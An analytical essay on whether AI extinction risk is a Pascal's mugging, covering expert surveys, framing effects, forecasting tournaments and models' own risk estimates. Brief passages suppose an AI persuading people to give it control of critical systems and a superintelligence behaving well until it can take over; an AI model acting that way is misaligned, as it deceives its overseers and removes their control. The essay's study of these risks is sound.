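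The respondents didn't have much sympathy for public alarm either, so it is hard to see them as campaigners. When AI Impacts asked some of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, about 55 per cent said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

The researchers were divided on the pace of AI progress. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 34 per cent said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose slower progress, and 29 per cent chose the current speed. But 72 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

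Kauk put the general version of the question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. He thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including published surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Similar answers from several chatbots are therefore not independent estimates of the risk.

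### What about the people who didn't reply?

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was 10 per cent, down from about 17 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023, and a lower rate leaves more room for worried researchers to be over-represented.

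In October 2025, while the results of the 2024 round were still unpublished, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replied to this and other criticisms in the AI Impacts FAQ. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 per cent, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect only around 10 per cent. The response was therefore fairly normal for a survey of its size, though the sample could still be biased.

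Her evidence about what people knew when they decided to take part is more persuasive. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. People could look at three pages of questions before they had to answer any, and only the third page mentioned extinction. About 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95 per cent reached the end, so hardly any of them can have quit because of the survey's subject.

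Grace also looked at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, beyond at most a few conversations. Their median estimate was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample in 2023. Since they had barely thought about the danger, worry about it is unlikely to be why they filled in the survey.

Only 10.3 per cent of respondents in 2023 called the subject a particular interest of theirs. If all of them were activists who gave the highest answers in the survey, removing them would shift the median to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which AI Impacts reports is still 5 per cent.

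The 2024 median, by contrast, would drop below 10 per cent if the most worried tenth of respondents were removed. Only 51 per cent of all respondents gave 10 per cent or more, and that share would fall to about 46 per cent among those who remained. A defender is therefore safer quoting 5 per cent than 10.

None of this shows what the majority who didn't respond think. Some researchers avoid the survey because of their opinions, such as a dislike of the attention that long-term risks get. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them gave reasons of this kind. That is far too few responses to estimate how common such reasons are.

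AI Impacts knows something about the backgrounds of those who didn't reply. In 2023 women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, and those who replied expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to reply, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. The two biases partly offset each other, and the first is limited because women made up only about a tenth of the researchers.

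Suppose the critics are completely right, and every researcher who ignored the 2024 survey thinks the risk is exactly zero. The median among everyone invited would then be zero, and the usual form of the reply would fail. But the mean would be about a tenth of the respondents' mean of 18.2 per cent, or 1.8 per cent. Someone who gave every invited researcher equal weight would still have a credence about 18,000 times higher than one in a million.

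Surveys of people already concerned about AI risk give higher estimates than ESPAI. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety, the median was 25 per cent. When the audience at a Harvard event chose between ranges, the median answer was 40 to 60 per cent. Neither result shows what the field as a whole believes.

The same goes for a series of interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research released after the resignations and warnings of September 2026. The interviews are with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, one of whom puts the chance of extinction at about half. smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits the sample isn't representative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and safety teams are over-represented.

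ESPAI probably under-represents researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies have published less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. That could matter if these researchers know things about the latest models that outsiders don't. It isn't obvious which way surveying more of them would move the median, because the employees who speak publicly about extinction are a self-selected group.

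Surveys by other researchers provide a rough check on ESPAI. Grace and colleagues mention one from 2019, in which 524 of 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors (about 20 per cent) replied. The median chance they gave of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2 per cent, less than half of ESPAI's usual figure. In 2022 another team asked computational linguists whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36 per cent agreed. These results make the risk look lower than ESPAI's do, but a median of 2 per cent would still answer a critic who thinks experts put the risk at one in a quadrillion.

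### How much does the wording matter?

In the 2024 round, the date for a 50% chance was 2042 for every *task* and 2098 for every *occupation*. These dates are 56 years apart, though they should be close, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The gap was wider in earlier rounds.

AI Impacts doesn't know why. The group asked about occupations first considers particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may make full automation seem further away. Only the group asked about tasks is told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Still, the respondents probably had no settled view about when machines would overtake them.

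The forecast date also depends on whether respondents are asked for a number of years or a probability. In 2023, some respondents received a probability, such as 50 per cent, and estimated how many years it would take to reach it. Others received a number of years and estimated the probability. The first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34.

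The answers about extinction varied too:

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median (per cent) | Mean (per cent) | Share giving at least 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 5 | 9 | 38 |
| General version | 1,321 | 5 | 16.2 | 47 |
| Losing control of AI | 661 | 10 | 19.4 | 51 |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5 | 14.4 | 41 |

Researchers asked about a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about any catastrophe caused by AI, and the same thing happened in 2022. The second question includes the first, so the first can't be more probable. No individual researcher contradicted herself, because nobody saw both questions. Perhaps mentioning a specific cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

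The first row is also odd, because its mean is only 9 per cent. Almost everyone who answered one of the other three questions also answered this one, and here they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should raise the risk if anything. People apparently assign less to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes.

These differences are too large for the surveys to settle whether the true figure is 5 or 10 per cent, but the reply to the mugging charge depends only on a rough order of magnitude. If the true figure were one in a million, an estimate of 5 per cent would be too high by a factor of 50,000, but none of the questions in the table moved the mean by much more than a factor of two.

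One experiment did find that the way a question is asked can change estimates by roughly as much as a critic needs. As Grace and colleagues point out, a team led by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger asked college graduates about the existential risk from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. A million-fold reduction would turn ESPAI's 5 per cent into 1 in 20 million, which is easily low enough for the Pascal's mugging objection to apply.

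AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who answer 5 per cent mean a tiny probability. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to give a whole-number percentage, would choose 0 or 1. Many respondents also answered 10 per cent or higher, and it would be strange if all of them meant tiny probabilities too.

The point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because some people may use 5 per cent as a polite way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", without having compared it with anything. The point about higher answers is stronger, because someone who writes 30 or 50 per cent does not mean that the danger is negligible. About a quarter of the respondents in 2024 gave at least 25 per cent.

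Grace also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have had time to compare it with other improbable events, give answers similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. This gives defenders some support, though people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to spend time thinking about it. It also isn't clear that the lower answers in the experiment were more accurate. Showing people the odds of a lightning strike may help them think about small probabilities, or it may just anchor them to a small number.

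### What are researchers most worried about?

Critics can also point to surveys in which existential risk hardly features. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that included an open question about their concerns. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

This is probably the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts describes as 53 per cent larger than its own 2023 round. The FAQ criticises the survey for having a response rate of 4 per cent, not explaining clearly how invitees were chosen, and apparently excluding a fifth of the completed answers. AI Impacts has an interest in making a rival look worse, but a response rate of 4 per cent leaves even more room for bias than one of 10 or 15 per cent.

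In any case, the 3 per cent doesn't contradict ESPAI. A homeowner whose main worry is damp can still think there is a 1 per cent chance of a serious fire, and buy insurance against it. ESPAI's respondents show the same pattern. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46 and 43 per cent for two scenarios in which powerful AI has the wrong goals or causes a catastrophe.

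In October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a small online poll of 103 researchers, with similar results. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most of them saw the greatest dangers in how people would use AI and in its effects on society. But 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible.

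With so few respondents, even a random sample could be off by nine or ten percentage points. The word "plausible" could also mean a 1 per cent chance to one person and 50 per cent to another. Asking people for their main concern doesn't show how likely they think it is either, since they may choose a danger because it is likely, severe or already here. Surveyors have to ask for a number to find out whether researchers think the chance of catastrophe is tiny.

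## Can anyone put a meaningful number on the risk?

Researchers asked for a probability in a survey will usually give one, even if they have no way to calculate it. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write a newsletter about AI, argued in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a way to calculate the existential risk from AI. They give the example of announcing an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. We would ask for their evidence, and if they had none we would ignore them, even though the probability is so high.

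If the experts' 5 or 10 per cent is no better founded than that, the usual reply to the Pascal's mugging charge fails at its third step, which relies on expert judgement as evidence of how large the chance is. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and that people who forecast extinction from AI have none of these.

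### Past cases and theories

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from what happened to similar drivers. Forecasters call the similar cases a reference class, and choosing one always takes some judgement. The insurer might compare the driver with people in her city or people of her age, and the two estimates might differ by about 20 per cent, which the company can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of forecasting skill, gives the example of Greece's possible exit from the euro. It looked unprecedented in 2015, but it could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

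For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI, or whether people would lose control of it. The estimate also depends largely on which class is chosen. A sceptic can point to thousands of inventions that did not end humanity, while a pessimist can cite the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent animal, arrived. These examples don't show which group advanced AI belongs to.

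A good enough theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ever destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how impacts become rarer as they get larger, so they can estimate how often impacts larger than any observed would happen. They then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. Other people can check each part of that model.

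AI forecasters have nothing similar. Some predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would stay in control. Breaking the danger into steps, as 80,000 Hours does with its four claims, doesn't supply a probability for each step. If each claim has a 1 in 2 chance of being true given the ones before it, the overall risk is 1 in 16, but if each has a 1 in 10 chance, the risk is 1 in 10,000.

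### Would a good record help?

A forecaster who has often been right can ask people to trust a figure she can't explain. This works well for elections and wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for AI risk, since a good record of predicting elections wouldn't convince us to believe someone's forecast about aliens.

Narayanan and Kapoor add a statistical objection. In their example, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports a probability below 1 per cent, so she overstates some rare risks by a factor of thousands. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts for F to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G under one common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under another, the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect G's fault from her record.

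The numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about a rare event. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. A simpler test is to take 300 unrelated events to which someone gives a 1 per cent chance each. She should expect about three to happen. If none does, she is probably overestimating, because the chance of that would be just under 5 per cent if she were right.

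So we could test whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks in general. But testing a forecast of one in a million the same way would take about three million questions, and a forecaster who is accurate about rare floods and coups could still be badly wrong about AI.

Waiting for the answer doesn't help much either. Tetlock's usual method is to define the event, set a deadline and see what happens. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of everyone. Survival is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone is evenly split between a 10 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of extinction within ten years. If humanity survives the ten years, she should raise her credence in the lower figure only from 50 to about 52 per cent.

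Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0 gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of her range.

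The last point is less damaging than it looks. If a forecaster is evenly split between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1 in 200. That is only a factor of two below her higher figure, but it is also the probability she should use in an expected-value calculation.

### What the critics don't claim

In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in Normal Tech, with a new preface, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They want policymakers to understand that these figures, unlike almost all the other forecasts they see, do not come from "a validated model or method". They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and Narayanan himself advises a panel of AI forecasters.

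Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* accepts expected-utility reasoning as a case for spending money on some unlikely disasters. It cites a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory pandemic killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of preparing at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Governments should have listened to that warning, the article argues. But it rejects the same reasoning for existential risk from AI, arguing that there is no well-grounded account of how the harm would come about.

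This is the complaint about evidence, and it doesn't imply that the probability is tiny. The 2024 essay mentions that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that her figure was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. A thousandth of her figure is 0.015 per cent. They don't offer that as an estimate, but it is still 150 times one in a million.

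Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, wants claims that people can prove or disprove. Otherwise, she told CNN in an article carried by Scripps News, scientific claims start to resemble religious ones. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, wants measurable evidence before anyone makes laws. He points out that designs for chemical weapons are freely available online, but we rarely see the weapons because governments control the materials.

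Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks such details are beside the point, since an AI that could improve itself would find methods humans can't imagine. He has a point, since a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without predicting a single move. But she can be sure because she knows the champion's results, and nobody has such results for a superintelligent machine. Soares's answer explains why he can't describe the route to extinction, but also makes it harder to say what evidence would show that he was wrong.

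Taken strictly, Khlaaf's demand would rule out assigning a probability to any single event, including a critic's claim that extinction from AI is very unlikely. A single outcome can't disprove a forecast of 10 per cent or of one in a billion. Forecasters can partly meet her demand by asking about smaller disasters, defining each one and setting a deadline for it.

### What skilled forecasters say

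In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, with Tetlock among the organisers, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants included AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts. Over several months they estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded. Normal Tech gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

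| | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25 per cent | 3 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38 per cent | 1 per cent |

The superforecasters' median estimate for a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, was 2.1 per cent. Both questions have a deadline and, unlike ESPAI's, do not cover outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future.

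The experts' median estimate of extinction risk is about eight times the superforecasters', but the most sceptical quarter of experts gave lower figures than the typical superforecaster. Months of argument and financial incentives changed few minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer. For example, an AI might persuade people to give it control of critical systems, or it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

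Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters if they had to choose, because earlier research found that subject experts forecast less well than people trained in forecasting. One participant gives a less favourable account in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, though it covers only his own group. He writes that the organisers apparently counted him as a superforecaster although he isn't one, and that a member of his group thought humanity could die out only if God decided it.

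Skilled forecasters don't always give low estimates either. According to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a group of nine expert forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent. The philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes that predictions are scattered "because we are clueless", although she suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. The scatter shows that many forecasters must be badly wrong, but not that all of them are. Someone completely clueless would also have no reason to prefer the superforecasters.

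### Sceptics and worriers together

The Institute next brought 22 people together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned side, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two sides spent weeks looking for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might bring them closer to agreement.

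Neither side changed its view much. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the twenty-percentage-point gap by about one point. Much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that weren't specific to AI, so facts about AI unsurprisingly did little to settle it.

The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer on a longer timescale. Asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics said 30 per cent and the concerned group said 40. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent therefore reflects the deadline and the severity of the outcome, and doesn't mean they think AI is safe.

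The gap between 0.12 and 20 per cent doesn't measure how far forecasters in general disagree, because, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out, the Institute picked the two sides for their disagreement. It is still informative that people who had agreed to represent the sceptical side, and had heard the best arguments against it, put the risk above 1 in 1,000.

### The 2026 forecasts

In May and June 2026 the Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about disasters of different sizes. The largest was a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. At today's population, that is more than 830 million people.

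The table shows the median expert's answers, which depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030. Slow progress means AI is still only a capable assistant by then, while rapid progress means it can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical work. The conditional figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the overall figures come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

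| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Rapid | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| No assumption | 0.3 per cent | 2 per cent | – |

The figures are fairly consistent with each other. If progress could only be slow or rapid, both overall figures would imply about a one-in-four chance of rapid progress. Medians don't have to combine this neatly, and consistent estimates can still be wrong, but the experts don't seem to have picked these numbers at random.

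Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would frighten governments into acting before a larger one.

The Institute also asked how likely it was that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 per cent, higher than the median expert's 62 per cent and the public's 35 per cent.

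Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones, which we can observe. Astronomers reason this way about asteroids. The method should work for AI if a catastrophe is a larger version of the incidents forecasters expect most, such as cyberattacks and errors in power or water systems. It won't work nearly as well if the main danger is a superintelligent system that behaves well until it can take over, because there may be no smaller cases to count.

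### Is the mugger a fair comparison?

Even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is 12 trillion times the probability that Bostrom's Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise. But Pascal made his number up and could as easily have said one in a trillion, so the ratio is meaningless if the forecasters' numbers are guesses too.

A better comparison is with risks that people already take precautions against, for which some defenders suggest a threshold of one in a million. The sceptics' figure is 1,200 times higher, so it would still exceed the threshold if it were a thousand times too high, though not if it were a million times too high. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent for extinction corresponds to about 32 million expected deaths among people alive today, which is alarming even without counting future generations.

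A thousandfold error would be absurd in car insurance, but it is a real possibility in estimates of AI risk, because how the question is asked can apparently change the answer by even more than that.

### One in how many?

In an experiment by Ezra Karger's team, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when they saw the odds of some rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". The same drop would turn the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent into about 1 in 260 million. The expected death toll would fall from 32 million to 32. At the dam's price of $2 million a life, eliminating the danger would then be worth only about $63 million. Anyone who wanted to spend more would have to appeal to future generations, as the critics say.

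This threatens the defenders' reply more directly than a low response rate does, because even a biased sample shows what some researchers think. If the same researcher would write 5 per cent on one form and 1 in 20 million on another, she has no settled opinion on whether the chance is minute, and the defender's evidence depends on how the form was designed.

No published experiment of this kind appears to have tested machine-learning researchers. They handle probabilities at work, which may make their estimates steadier than the public's, but few of them have to judge the chance of an event that has never happened. The experiment on graduates also changed both the examples and the form of the answer at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

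A better test would randomly assign researchers to four groups, varying whether they see the examples and whether they answer as a percentage or as "1 in X". It would also ask about a few risks whose frequency we know, to see which format produces more accurate answers. Both formats can influence the answers. People who answer in percentages may treat 1 as the smallest number available. People who answer "1 in X" can divide their estimate by ten by typing another zero, and someone who only means "very unlikely" may not care much whether X is a million or a billion.

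This result doesn't necessarily defeat the reply. If researchers' answers fell a thousandfold, the median of 5 per cent would become 1 in 20,000, which is still 415,000 expected deaths. However, quoting "10 per cent" as the risk would no longer be justified.

### When many sources agree

Kauk asked 241 language models, which might not share people's difficulty with small numbers, for a probability between 0 and 1. Each model could use as many decimal places as it needed, so nothing pushed the answers towards whole percentages. The median was still 10 per cent.

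As these answers aren't independent, they don't count as 241 separate votes. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two sources. Averaging n of them is then as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.5, 241 models are worth about two independent estimates. Even at a correlation of 0.1, they are worth fewer than ten, and adding another thousand models would barely raise that number. Nobody has measured the true correlation, because nobody knows the right answer to compare the estimates with. It could easily be high, since the models' training data overlap so much.

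Kauk found that estimates from newer models vary less. The standard deviation was 3.4 percentage points for models released from 5 March 2026 onwards, compared with 5.5 for older ones. The estimates didn't rise. The newer models might be getting more accurate, or they might simply share more training data. Kauk suggests testing this by keeping published estimates out of the training data and checking whether the models still produce estimates of 10 per cent.

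More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model in the cheapest group gave 7 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent in the most expensive group. Simple copying doesn't obviously explain this difference. Price is a crude measure of ability, though, and even the cheapest models gave estimates that are far from minute.

The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes forecasts by a group of leading language models. Harford reports that these forecasts put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to learn how quickly their performance declines on unusual ones.

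Their answers are also close to those of the Institute's human experts, who said 0.3 and 2 per cent. This agreement offers little reassurance, because the models' figures were probably influenced by human forecasts.

People also copy one another's estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament rewarded forecasters partly for predicting each other's answers, because nobody could wait until 2100 to score them. Now that its medians are public, entrants in a similar contest can do well by staying close to them. A writer on Astral Codex Ten says he lowered his own estimate when superforecasters first gave low figures, but doesn't intend to lower it again each time they repeat them. Defenders likewise shouldn't raise their estimates each time another expert says 10 per cent.

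### Does ignorance favor a small number?

Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk. In a comment on their newsletter, formerly called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asks how they can know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

This question applies even more to anyone who calls AI risk a Pascal's mugging on the grounds that the estimates are worthless. Rejecting the estimates leaves them without a number, so they need some other reason to think the chance is minute, such as an argument that superintelligent AI is impossible or would be easy to control.

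Defenders can make the opposite mistake. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter objects that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so each decade should start with a probability far below 1 per cent, and only evidence should raise it.

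The commenter's starting point depends on how many decades she counts. If she spreads the chance evenly over the next thousand years, each decade gets exactly 1 per cent. To get a hundredth of that, she has to spread it over 100,000 years. And a decade in which large companies are trying to build the technology is hardly a random choice. But she is right that uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee 1 per cent, because there are more than a hundred mutually exclusive stories about how the next decade could go, and they can't all have a 1 per cent chance.

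Even if she grants the 1 per cent, that is only the chance that superintelligence arrives. She also needs the chance that it then kills everyone, and she can't derive that from ignorance either. The argument that powerful AI may be hard to control keeps the estimate up, as does the fact that many informed people find that argument plausible.

### Deciding without an agreed number

Another reply is that nobody can avoid estimating the risk. A minister who takes no action on AI is implicitly judging it safe enough, whether or not she writes down a figure. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues for writing estimates down so that other people can check who turns out to be right. This works for forecasts of AI progress, but less well for forecasts of extinction.

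The minister's choice reveals less about her beliefs than this reply suggests. Suppose she turns down a $10 billion program that would cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth of its size. If we count only the 8.3 billion people alive today and value each life at $2 million, the program's benefits equal its cost when the risk is about 0.006 per cent, or 1 in 16,600. She may think the risk is lower. But she may also think the program wouldn't work or would do harm elsewhere, in which case she could refuse it even if she put the risk at 20 per cent.

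It isn't even clear what her figure should assume about everyone else's efforts to reduce the risk. A reader of the Normal Tech essay notes that we can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one. That makes no sense for AI, because people build it, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway. A forecaster who says 5 per cent may be assuming a great deal of safety work or hardly any. The Institute's separate figures for slow and rapid progress clarify the assumed pace of progress, but not the assumed amount of safety work.

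Military planners often manage without an agreed probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, notes that planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first settling how likely it is. They look for situations that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. This is sensible, but deciding what is plausible still requires a rough probability, and a critic who thinks of AI risk as a mugging will say that the risk isn't plausible.

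Instead of assigning a single probability to a risk, a person can use a range of values that she thinks the evidence allows, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. If every value in the range favors the same choice, she can make that choice without narrowing the range. In a comment on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a researcher recommends starting from the decision and working out how high the risk would have to be to change it.

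The estimates from the two sides of the Institute's collaboration range from 0.12 to 20 per cent. If we treat the catastrophe as extinction for simplicity, the whole range is above the 0.006 per cent at which the $10 billion program breaks even. Sceptics and worriers should therefore both support the program, provided they believe it would work as promised. If the same reduction in risk cost $10 trillion, because it meant holding back AI across the economy, the break-even point would be 6 per cent. That is inside the range, so the two sides would disagree about whether to support it.

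Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worth having whether the risk is high or negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. This range leads to much the same conclusion about very expensive restrictions, but it supports a good deal of moderately expensive work that would be wasted if the risk were negligible.

A range rules out minute values only if the people who chose it had a reason to exclude them. A critic who takes the "1 in X" experiment seriously could lower the bottom of the range to one in a billion, and the $10 billion program would no longer pass at every value. But if she gave even a 1 in 10 chance to the true figure being 1 per cent, her overall credence would be at least 0.1 per cent.

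That is why estimates with enormous uncertainty often come out at a few per cent. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, but stresses that the uncertainty in such calculations spans several orders of magnitude and that an average can mislead. The 1.6 per cent should be read as a rough estimate by someone who thinks the danger may be very small, can't rule out that it is large, and has to decide what to do before finding out.

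## Does a high risk of catastrophe mean that anyone can reduce it?

Someone who accepts a baseline risk of 1.6 per cent, or the surveys' 5 or 10 per cent, still needs to know how much her own action would change that risk before she gives money or changes jobs. In April 2026 Elliott Thornley argued in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that people who call AI safety a Pascal's mugging get this wrong, and so do people who reply that it can't be one because p(doom) is high.

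### A coin flip at the end of time

Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time. Everyone goes to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is a 1 in a bajillion chance that he is telling the truth, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent.

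Thornley expects that nobody would hand over their wallet after hearing this. Paying makes a difference only if the stranger is honest and the coin would otherwise have landed tails. The chance of both is half of 1 in a bajillion, so with 10 bajillion people at stake, you would save an expected five. If the stranger had instead said that hell was certain unless you paid, you would save an expected ten. The offer is absurd either way, because nearly all the improbability comes from the stranger's claim about himself rather than from the coin.

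One commenter said he might well pay, because a world in which God flips coins is so far outside his experience that he wouldn't trust his judgement in it. But he agreed that the offer would still be a mugging if the danger were an asteroid with an even chance of hitting the Earth.

For any action meant to prevent a catastrophe,

chance of making a difference = r × e

where r is the baseline risk and e is the chance that the action would prevent the catastrophe if it were otherwise going to happen. Since e can't be more than 1, the baseline risk is a ceiling. If r is one in a quadrillion, nobody can have a better chance than that of preventing the catastrophe, and the critics are right. If r is 10 per cent, the answer depends on e, which could be a half or one in a quadrillion. Estimates of baseline risk can therefore defeat one version of the charge, but they can't show that a particular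 person has any influence. A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* who works in AI safety calls this the strongest form of the objection to joining the field.

Thornley thinks that an ordinary reader's chance of reducing the risk is "high, or at least high enough". He argues that the outcome is still open and that everyone is at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and heads of AI companies who will shape it. He concludes that the chance is far better than 1 in a bajillion.

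That is surely right, but a chance can be much higher than 1 in a bajillion and still be very small. If each of four people in a chain has a 1 in 10 chance of persuading the next, the message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through to the president. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, it is 1 in 100 million. The president must then be able to prevent the catastrophe and choose to do so. Millions of other people with other messages are just as close to him.

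### One researcher's chance

Robert Wiblin has tried to supply a number. He compared work on existential risk with political campaigning in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either* (2012), and a few years later he set out a calculation for AI.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that people create superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30 per cent chance that they can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier. Five suitable people start now and continue for the rest of their careers. They raise the chance of a solution by a hundredth of that 30 per cent, or 0.3 percentage points. The team's chance of making the difference is then

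0.10 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.0003

or 0.03 per cent. Each member's share is 0.006 per cent, about 1 in 16,700.

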